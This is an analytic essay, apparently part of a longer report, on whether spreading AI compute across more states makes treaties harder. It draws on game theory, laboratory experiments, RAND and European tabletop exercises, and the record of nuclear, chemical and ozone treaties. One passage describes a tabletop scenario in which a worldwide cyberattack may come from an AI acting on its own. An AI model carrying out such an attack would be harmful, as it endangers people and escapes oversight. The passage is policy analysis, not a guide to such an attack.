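States can also act in blocs. Schelling shows that if two equal coalitions each decide for all their members, the many-player dilemma becomes a two-player game that may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Depending on the payoffs, each bloc may prefer restraint whatever the other does, or prefer to match the other's choice. Thirty states in two disciplined blocs could therefore be easier to coordinate than five that act separately, although someone still has to keep each bloc together.

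### Whether a large group would carry out its threat

Grim trigger works in theory because every state expects one violation to end cooperation for good. In practice, the states could agree to resume cooperation soon after a violation. The threat does not deter a state that expects this.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore adds the condition that states must not prefer to renegotiate once someone has cheated. In place of grim trigger, Barrett uses a milder rule called Getting-Even. After one year of cheating, the offender must restrain for a year while all the others take a year off. During that year each of the others gets *b* from the offender's restraint and bears no cost. If they forgave the offender and resumed cooperation at once, each would get *nb* − *c*. They will carry out the punishment only if *b* is at least *nb* − *c*, which means

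*n* ≤ (*b* + *c*) / *b*.

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.75, the limit is 2.33, so at most two states can sustain full cooperation. With two states, the injured state gets 0.75 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving. With ten, each punisher gets 0.75 by punishing and 6.5 by forgiving, and hardly any government would give up that much to punish. If a total benefit of 1.5 is instead split equally among the states, the limit is three.

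This reverses the optimistic column of the table. Ten states need very little patience to keep the agreement because a collapse would do them so much harm, but for the same reason nobody would believe they would let it collapse.

Barrett concludes that many states can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. For example, if each state loses 149 units by restraining itself and its restraint gives every state, including itself, 1 unit, then 150 states can sustain an agreement, but each ends up only 1 unit better off. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found in two models that agreements without an outside enforcer do little when many countries share a resource.

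Barrett's 1998 paper also models states that always keep their promises but can choose whether to sign. Signatories decide jointly, and each outsider acts in its own interest. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.75, only two states sign, however many there are, and the rest free-ride. If there are ten states, each signatory gets 0.5, each outsider gets 1.5, and the total gain is 20% of what full cooperation would bring. With the split benefit, seven of the ten sign and the group achieves 70% of a much smaller potential gain, but each signatory is only 0.05 better off than with no agreement. A long list of signatories can therefore mean that the members had little to gain.

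Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally comply with treaties because they accept a norm of keeping promises. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little. Both sides can be partly right in Barrett's model. Even if states always kept their promises, this would add no cooperation when the burden on each participating state is the same however many take part, because no norm obliges a state to sign.

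Barrett's limit is less firm than it looks, however, because it depends on requiring that no punishing state would gain by forgiving the offender. Suppose instead that the ten states in the 0.75 example let just one of them take a year off from restraint while the offender and the other eight restrain. That one state gets 6.75 during the punishment, more than the 6.5 it gets from normal cooperation, so it would lose by calling the punishment off. The offender gets 6.75 in the year it cheats and 5.75 in the year it makes amends, a total of 12.5, compared with 13 for two years of restraint. Very patient states in a group of ten would therefore be deterred from cheating. With the split benefit, six states would have to take the year off.

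The eight bystanders would still prefer to forgive the offender, since they get only 5.75 each that year, so the arrangement holds only if forgiveness requires the punishing state's consent. World trade rules similarly let the injured country retaliate within set limits while the others go on trading normally. Barrett's limit therefore rules out only large agreements whose sole penalty is for everyone to stop cooperating.

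### More states, more chances for something to go wrong

The models so far concern whether states will keep an agreement, but the number of states can also matter when there is no agreement. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind losing to a rival, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

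If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*) as long as this is below 1. The risk of disaster is then

1 − *μ*/(*en*).

A team with more rivals has less reason to be careful. A small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra danger counts against it only if it wins. In a race among *n* teams, its chance of winning is just 1/*n*, so the danger matters less to each team as *n* grows.

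With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three, 90% for ten and 97% for thirty. A third team adds 17 percentage points, while an eleventh adds less than one. The early entrants add most of the risk, which partly supports the people Carnegie interviewed who feared a third or fourth competitor. But *e* and *n* enter the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity among ten teams reduces the risk as much as removing five of them.

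More teams also increase the risk when every team knows everyone's capability. They can reduce it only when each team knows just its own. In that case, at an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five increases the risk from 56% to 72% if *μ* is 1, but reduces it from 2.1% to 0.5% if *μ* is 6. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so only the least capable teams take risks. The best of five teams is less likely to be that weak than the better of two.

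All the teams in this model have the same prospects before the race begins. A state with 1% of the world's compute has worse prospects than the United States, so counting every compute holder as a racer would greatly overstate the danger. The model also describes what happens without coordination. It implies that states have more reason to want an agreement as serious competitors multiply, but it does not show that an agreement would be harder to reach.

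A large group can also cause harm when nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could take some irreversible step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one takes it is

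1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

In their example, the step does harm equal to one standard deviation of the agents' errors, which makes *p* about 16%. The chance that at least one agent takes it is then about 50% with four agents and, by the same formula, 82% with ten. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model has this structure, because a single well-meaning developer or government with a copy can make that decision for everyone.

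The same mathematics applies when any one agent can block something good, as when a treaty takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in such positions share their reasoning, or become more cautious about acting alone as the group grows. In one version of their model, the best rule for two agents is to act only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54, and for four agents the threshold rises to 1. Agents who know how many others could act can therefore reduce the problem without talking to each other, though each has to accept that its own judgement may be the one that is wrong.

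Cheating on a treaty follows the same formula. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, independently of the others.

| Number of states | Chance that at least one cheats in a year | Average time until the first year with a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10.3 years |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 30 | 79% | 1.3 years |

An agreement that ends at the first violation would therefore last about ten years with two members and just over one year with thirty. To bring the yearly chance of a violation among thirty members down to 10%, each state's probability of cheating would have to fall from 5% to about 0.35%. This is a serious problem for grim trigger, which makes large groups look stable only because nobody in that model ever cheats by mistake or misjudgement.

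The table assumes that states cheat independently, which is a strong assumption. If good inspections deter all the states at once, or a crisis tempts them all at once, violations will cluster, and the chance of at least one will be lower for the same average rate of cheating. If one state's cheating provokes another's, as Oye fears, a first violation is worse than it appears in the table. The harm done by a single violation also matters. With thirty members, an agreement that could survive two states cheating in a year, but not three, would fail in only 19% of years, even though at least one state would cheat in most years.

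### Replies to the pessimistic models

Most of these models treat all states as equal, but states hold very unequal amounts of compute. Olson recognized that one member of a group may gain enough from a collective good to provide all of it alone, and he called such a group privileged. Restraint by the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute, and each additional state with a 1% share would add very little. Inequality helps less when any single violation would defeat the purpose of restraint. A state with a tiny share of the world's compute may still be able to break a cap on training, and a big holder's restraint does not make up for that.

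Payments can bring in states that would otherwise stay out. In the game with ten states and a constant benefit of 0.75, an outsider loses 0.25 by joining, while each existing member gains 0.75. Two founding members could therefore pay all eight outsiders to join for a total of 2 and end up with 5.5 each, instead of the 0.5 each gets when they are the only signatories. But each state they pay ends up with 6.75, so governments have a reason to hold out for payment, and a new compute holder may exaggerate its reluctance to get a better offer.

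Penalties that fall only on the offender do more to weaken the link between numbers and difficulty. Suppose that the others keep restraining themselves but take something worth *X* a year away from a cheat, such as trade or access to technology. A state that cheats every year gains *c* − *b* each time and loses *X* from the second year on. It is deterred if

*δX* ≥ *c* − *b*.

The penalty needed no longer depends on the number of states. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.75, a penalty worth a little over 0.25 a year deters a patient state whether the group has two members or thirty. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riding on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. But such a penalty works only if the other states want to impose it and the offender can't get what they withhold elsewhere. The number of states can therefore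 still matter, because each additional supplier of chips outside the agreement reduces *X*.

Oye's remedies include rules that define cheating clearly and bodies that organise collective punishment. States can also make a deal among fewer countries, though the gains are usually smaller. Such deals work better for trade, where two countries can open their markets to each other, than for an embargo, which a single outside supplier can defeat.

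Political scientists who study treaty design therefore distinguish the number of states an issue affects from the treaty's membership, which negotiators choose. When an issue affects more states, they expect the agreement to give more work to a central body, give each member less control, and cover more issues if members want different things and can trade one issue for another. Thirty states need 435 channels to exchange reports in pairs, but only thirty to report to one inspectorate. Votes can also be unequal, as in the International Monetary Fund, which gives more votes to the countries that contribute most.

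Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that an agreement can become deeper if it grows in stages, beginning with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others as they come closer to its standards. Suppose that, of ten states, one would accept at most 10% of an ideal set of safeguards, the next 20%, and so on up to 100%. A treaty that imposed the same duties on all ten could require only 10%. The three most willing states could instead sign one at 80% and let each of the others join when it is ready to accept that level. Proposals for treaties that start with a small core of states rely on similar reasoning.

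Large organisations may not have grown this way. Gilligan (2004) points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade admitted India, one of the most protectionist states, in 1948, and that much of the agreement's later growth came from giving members' former colonies easy entry. The founders of the International Monetary Fund wanted it to be as broad as possible from the start. Waiting also has a particular drawback for AI, since a state that stays outside can keep acquiring compute and may bargain from a stronger position when it asks to join. Members can prevent this only if they control something the latecomer needs and none of them would rather sell it than wait.

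## Experiments and exercises on group size and cooperation

Since around 1980, economists have had students play a public-goods game that closely resembles the one in which a state gives up 1 by showing restraint and every state gains 0.75. Each round, every player gets some tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earns its owner 1, while a token in the group account earns every member a fixed return, such as 0.75. A selfish player therefore keeps everything, although in a group of four each token contributed produces 3 in total.

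Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, then tested groups of up to 100 and report 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Most of these students played for up to three points on their course grade, because paying 100 people at a time was too expensive. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015), in *Cooperation in small groups*, had 364 students play in groups of two to eight. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, connected four German laboratories so that up to 100 students could play at once for cash. The table shows the average share of tokens that players gave over ten rounds. Nosenzo and colleagues calculated the figures for the two older studies from the original data.

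| Experiment | Return to each member per token | Share of tokens given, by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.30 | 4 players: 13%; 10 players: 29% |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | 4: 50%; 10: 46% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.30 | 4: 18%; 10: 26%; 40: 44%; 100: 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 4: 43%; 10: 44%; 40: 39%; 100: 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.30 | 4: 11%; 8: 23% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 2: 72%; 3: 55%; 4: 65%; 8: 49% |
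| Weimann and colleagues | 0.02 | 60: 11%; 100: 13% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 0.04 | 60: 20%; 100: 23% |

At a return of 0.30, larger groups generally gave more. At 0.75, neither of the two older studies found a clear difference between groups of four and larger groups, but Nosenzo and colleagues found that pairs gave much more than groups of eight. At this return, groups of every size in their study started by giving about three quarters of their tokens. Pairs kept this up until the last round, while larger groups gave less and less.

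Nosenzo and colleagues think that group size has two opposing effects on cooperation. A token does more good in a larger group, which makes people more willing to give it. But cooperation also breaks down more easily, perhaps because many people cooperate only while everyone else does, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who never will. If one person in ten never cooperates, 19% of pairs include at least one such person, compared with 57% of groups of eight. When the return is high, players already give so much at the start that the first effect can't increase giving much.

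### When members split the benefit

The same results also show what happens when a fixed benefit is split among more players. Each token given produces a total of 3 in a group of four with a return of 0.75 and in a group of ten with a return of 0.30. In Isaac and Walker's experiments, the groups of four gave 50% of their tokens and the groups of ten gave 29%. In the later experiments, they gave 43% and 26%. In Weimann and colleagues' experiments, each token produced a total of 2 in groups of eight with a return of 0.25, which gave 27%, and in groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, which gave 13%.

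Larger groups do worse when each member's return shrinks as the group grows, as Isaac and Walker also concluded. This matches the theoretical difference between a benefit that every state gets in full and one that states split. But the decline is less steep than Olson expected, since a group more than twelve times as large still gave about half as much.

Weimann and colleagues directly tested Olson's claim that large groups with tiny individual returns provide almost nothing, and they reject it. They propose that people cooperate when the advantage of doing so is obvious, and they measure this by the return minus 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of players. At a return of 1/*n*, giving a token just breaks even for the group. Going from four players to ten raises the difference from 0.05 to 0.20 at a return of 0.30, and from 0.50 to 0.65 at a return of 0.75. Both increases are 0.15, but the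 second should matter less because the advantage was already obvious. This explains the older results well, but it doesn't explain why Nosenzo and colleagues' pairs, with a difference of 0.25, gave more than their groups of eight, with a difference of 0.625.

The comparison between two players and eight is probably the most relevant to AI, because few states could train a frontier model. It gives some support to the fear that a third or fourth competitor would make cooperation harder. The results for groups of 40 and 100 give little reason to think that each further state would harm cooperation by a similar amount.

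These experiments isolate the effect of group size well, because experimenters can change it while keeping the rules the same. They are much worse at predicting how much governments would cooperate. Nosenzo and colleagues' players earned about £12 each, had equal resources, did not know who their partners were and could not talk to them. They also knew which round was the last, and gave much less in it, whereas states rarely know when their dealings will end. A student who gives half the tokens still provides half the possible benefit to the group, whereas a state that keeps only half its training runs under a cap has broken the agreement.

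### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In a standard public-goods game, every token contributed helps a little. Restraint in AI may instead achieve its main purpose only above some threshold. Manfred Milinski and colleagues developed a game with a threshold to study climate negotiations. Players contribute to a common fund over ten rounds, and if the total falls short of the threshold, they risk losing most of the money they kept.

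Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a one-round version on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

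When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups did. In another twenty groups the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and all twenty ended in disaster. Sixteen of them had bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four had faced at least an 80% chance of it.

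A player's own incentives explain most of this. Suppose the nine others buy 15 chips each. If the threshold is 150, a tenth player who buys nothing saves €6 but loses €0.75 in returns from those chips and €15 in the resulting disaster, so buying is better. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05 return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group would gain €2 from the same chip, so the players again face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

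More generally, if the threshold lies somewhere in a range *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only when

15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means a range of no more than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges and found a break close to where this calculation puts it. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided disaster. With 145 to 155, four in ten did.

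These experiments kept the group at ten, but the formula suggests how group size could matter. If the group doubles to twenty and the threshold doubles to 300, the same percentage uncertainty gives a range of 290 to 310. That 20-chip range is too wide, so the larger group needs to know the threshold about twice as precisely. This would apply if each new compute holder increased the total restraint that safety requires. If the threshold stayed at 150, twenty players could reach it with cheap chips alone, and newcomers would make the problem much easier.

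Nobody knows how much training compute would make a model catastrophically dangerous, and agreeing on a cap may not make up for that. A cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP would let everyone know whether a given training run exceeds it, but Barrett and Dannenberg's groups also had a target. Those facing a threshold between 100 and 200 chips proposed 166 on average and bought 77. This problem would also affect an agreement between two states, so it is a reason for pessimism about AI treaties that has little to do with how many states have compute.

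Later experiments suggest that uncertainty doesn't always prevent cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play Milinski's ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached that amount, compared with 30% when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. In some groups, a surprise warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, and 70% of these groups reached $120. Each condition had only ten groups, so the improvement from 30% to 70% could be due to chance.

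In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, then ran a larger online experiment with 750 people in groups of five. Uncertainty about the threshold had only a weak effect when the average threshold required half of the players' money. All groups reached that amount when they knew the threshold, and 80% did when they didn't. When it required three quarters of their money, the figures were 64% and 28%. Groups can therefore fail even with a known threshold when an agreement asks for a lot, which is a reason to compare how much treaties require before blaming their number of members.

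### Communication and punishment

Talking helps most when keeping a promise is already in the players' interest. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games with a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was unknown, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Many players had used their proposals mainly to get others to contribute.

Communication can also help unequal players divide the burden. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which three rich and three poor players had to reach a known threshold. The software prevented the rich from contributing in the first three rounds, and without communication they went on to contribute much less than the poor. When players could make pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, and groups avoided disaster far more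 often. In the larger online experiment, players' halfway pledges predicted what they gave, but their opening pledges did not. For AI, this suggests asking governments to renew their commitments as they learn more about the technology.

Even groups that communicated well could fail because of one player. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games with a known threshold, each of the two failures happened because one player bought far fewer chips than promised. Those were only two of 200 players, but as with cheating on a treaty, a lapse by at least one member becomes more likely as the group grows. A group can protect itself by aiming higher than it needs to, but that won't help when a single violation is enough to defeat an AI rule.

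In some experiments, players can also punish free-riders. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in the early 2000s that many people will pay to reduce a free-rider's earnings, even when they gain nothing by it, and that contributions rise as a result. Jeffrey Carpenter later found that larger groups with this option contributed no less than smaller ones, because their members went on punishing. Contributions fell when players couldn't observe everyone else. If governments behaved similarly, the number of states would matter less than whether they could see what the others were doing. However, punishing a free-rider in a laboratory costs pennies, and the target can't retaliate as a state could, for example by cutting off gas supplies.

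### Exercises with officials and experts

Tabletop exercises use people who know the subject instead of students, and an invented crisis instead of chips. Most of the recent exercises provide little evidence about negotiation because all the participants play the same government. RAND, a US research organisation, had run 52 sessions across nine AI crisis scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, who works on the series. In each two-hour session, participants act as advisers to the US president, and no one plays a foreign government with which they could reach an agreement.

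These sessions show how officials and experts might approach a deal. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about AI itself would give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants disagreed about whether to seek a deal even though they all faced the same number of rivals.

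Some exercises have more than one side. At an unofficial US-China meeting that DefenseScoop (2024) describes, participants discussed a case in which a faulty algorithm caused one invented country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The organisers used such cases to argue for more detailed rules, because broad principles would not be enough in a real incident. The exercise did not produce an agreement. Intelligence Rising, a board game about the race to build advanced AI, typically has four teams, which play AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that a race generally emerges, and that governments which think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader.

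Four teams were therefore enough for cooperation to break down, but these games can't show whether two teams would have cooperated better or ten worse. Testing this would require running the same scenario many times with different numbers of governments. Scenario writers also decide how dangerous the AI is and what each side knows, and participants who lose a war don't suffer its real consequences.

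The exercises are more useful for finding practical problems that the spread of AI could make worse. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario about a worldwide cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. Every additional state capable of such an attack would add a suspect. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs of a scenario in which several states and other groups race to build biological weapons with AI's help. The 119 participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. A country can build much of that without its rivals' consent.

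*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing their country's cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a model from a company that the government had funded, which gave ministers some influence over the company. Ministers lost that influence when a second developer published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The officials debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. They concluded that they needed international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiating during the crisis took too long.

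## The record of earlier arms control and environmental treaties

Governments have used treaties to limit dangerous technologies for more than a century, often when many states could obtain them. These treaties have not tended to do worse when more of their parties had the relevant capability, as they would have if the argument about compute held more generally. Nearly every state has joined the treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, and both have achieved most of their aims. The United States and the Soviet Union failed three times to agree on anti-satellite weapons, even though no other states took part in the talks.

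### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

During his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that 10 to 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964. In 1963, as president, he feared that 15 to 25 might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) lists only nine nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

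The forecasters were roughly right about which states could build a nuclear bomb, but they wrongly assumed that those states would build one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes a 1963 US intelligence estimate that called the plutonium route "a well-marked trail" whose early stages looked much like a peaceful programme. About thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, and several of them could probably build a weapon within a few years. Counting the states with enough compute for a forbidden training run could similarly exaggerate the problem, because some of them may never attempt one.

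The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five states as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. These five promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology.

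Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the two superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Scholars disagree about whether they mainly coerced other states into joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or persuaded them with concessions. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working on one. Di Sario reports that Poland, Japan and South Korea are considering nuclear weapons of their own as confidence in American guarantees declines. The treaty is therefore not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons.

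Its membership of about 190 also overstates how much cooperation it achieved, because most members gave up something they could not build or did not want. The treaty required a real concession from perhaps two or three dozen states, and nearly all of them have kept to it. That is still a problem for the argument that coordination becomes harder as compute spreads, because two or three dozen is probably more states than could train a frontier model today.

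### Controls on nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries began meeting the next year to agree on common export rules, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It now has 48 member governments, because each country that learned to make nuclear equipment could undercut the members by staying outside.

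A larger group of nuclear suppliers leaves buyers fewer places to go, but it decides by consensus, and China has for years blocked India's attempt to join. The rules also did little to stop private middlemen. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a European company. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through workshops and traders in several countries. Supplier controls probably delayed some weapons programmes by years, but a determined buyer needed only a few gaps to get around them. In this part of the nuclear record, having more capable states clearly made control harder.

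### What inspectors check, and what they miss

The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, combine records of nuclear material with cameras, seals and visits. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field checks across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its checks for 2024 covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

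Nuclear verification is cheap by military standards. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to it for 2026, which is 39% of the agency's operational regular budget and about €130,000 per location. But member states have frozen the budget in cash terms while the amount of material to check keeps growing. The number of members is a poor guide to the workload, because a new enrichment plant adds much more work than a new member with hardly any nuclear material.

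Safeguards also give much more assurance about some states than about others. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of 190 states. For another 92, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion about 15 states that still have an outdated type of agreement meant for countries with little nuclear material. To rule out secret activities, the IAEA relies heavily on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

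Secret activities are where the serious violations have been. The IAEA's governing board has formally found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements.

| State | Year of finding | How the violation came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government reported an experiment by the old one |
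| North Korea | 1993 | IAEA samples contradicted its account of its plutonium, and US satellite images showed hidden waste sites |
| Libya | 2004 | Libya confessed after talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts |
| Iran | 2005 | An exiled opposition group revealed secret sites in 2002 |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007, and inspectors later found traces of uranium |

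North Korea was the only case that began with the IAEA's own measurements. In the others, inspectors mostly confirmed and added detail to what a war, a spy service, an opponent or a new government had revealed. The IAEA created the Additional Protocol because Iraq had hidden its weapons programme while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites.

Six violators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 56 years is a low rate. If about forty members were ever in a position to cheat, the rate is roughly 0.3% per state per year, slightly below the 0.35% that would keep the yearly chance of any violation among thirty states down to 10%. The forty is a guess, and the estimate leaves out undiscovered cheating. Still, most of the violators were not among the states with the most advanced nuclear industries. Libya and Syria depended heavily on foreign help, while Germany, Japan and Canada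 stayed within the rules. Only North Korea built a bomb, after announcing in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty.

Iran is an example of what can happen when inspectors suspect a violation but cannot confirm it or rule it out. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran failed to explain nuclear material at three undeclared locations, which the agency links to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again declared Iran in breach, and Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites. A year later, the IAEA had still not returned to the bombed sites and did not know what had happened to the material there.

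Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. Its head said in June 2026 that an interim US-Iran accord required inspections (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*), although an Iranian minister had just said there were no plans to allow them. Syria's case also remains open after 15 years, and Syria and the IAEA agreed on practical steps to resolve it only in August 2026 (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

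### Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons allow a fairly clean comparison. Each bans a whole class of weapons and has more than 180 members, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, visits chemical plants and has verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state can't refuse. The inspection can begin 12 hours after notification. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

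Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, but went on using chemical weapons despite inspections. The other members eventually suspended some of its rights. Even so, the convention has eliminated nearly all the world's known chemical weapons, with almost every state as a member.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Its worst known violation was by the Soviet Union, one of its three original sponsors, rather than by a state that joined later. After joining, the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme, and other states learned its extent only from defectors.

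Technology explains much of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Chemical weapons belonged to specialised military units, and inspectors can check for particular chemicals. But as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The building around it may also hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Politics also mattered. Negotiators spent years on an inspection scheme for biological weapons, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. Chemical companies had similar worries, which negotiators addressed by limiting what inspectors could see.

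### The ozone layer and other environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

New producers could have ruined the Montreal Protocol. China and India made few CFCs in 1987, but hundreds of millions of their people were about to buy refrigerators, and both countries stayed outside the treaty at first. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members also agreed to set up a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. The threat of trade restrictions gave China and India another reason to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

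Even large payments might achieve less in AI, because countries give up little power or prestige when they replace a refrigerant. The protocol also had unusually good monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, where the government then cracked down and emissions fell. The scientists needed no permission to sample air that had drifted across a border, but a training run leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere.

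In 2013, Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn and colleagues used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties to test whether deeper treaties generally attract fewer members. They divided depth into separate features of a treaty's text. Treaties with more specific obligations did attract fewer members, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no such effect. States were more likely to join treaties that offered them assistance, and procedures for settling disputes also tended to increase membership.

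This is probably the most direct statistical evidence on whether deeper treaties must have fewer members, and it suggests that inspections need not drive states away. But it is a limited guide to AI. Negotiators may include strict monitoring only when they already expect states to accept it, which would hide its deterrent effect. Environmental inspectors also rarely come near military secrets.

### Test bans and the cost of checking

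In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the three governments signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections. Only three governments were negotiating, so a larger number of parties can't explain the failure to ban all tests.

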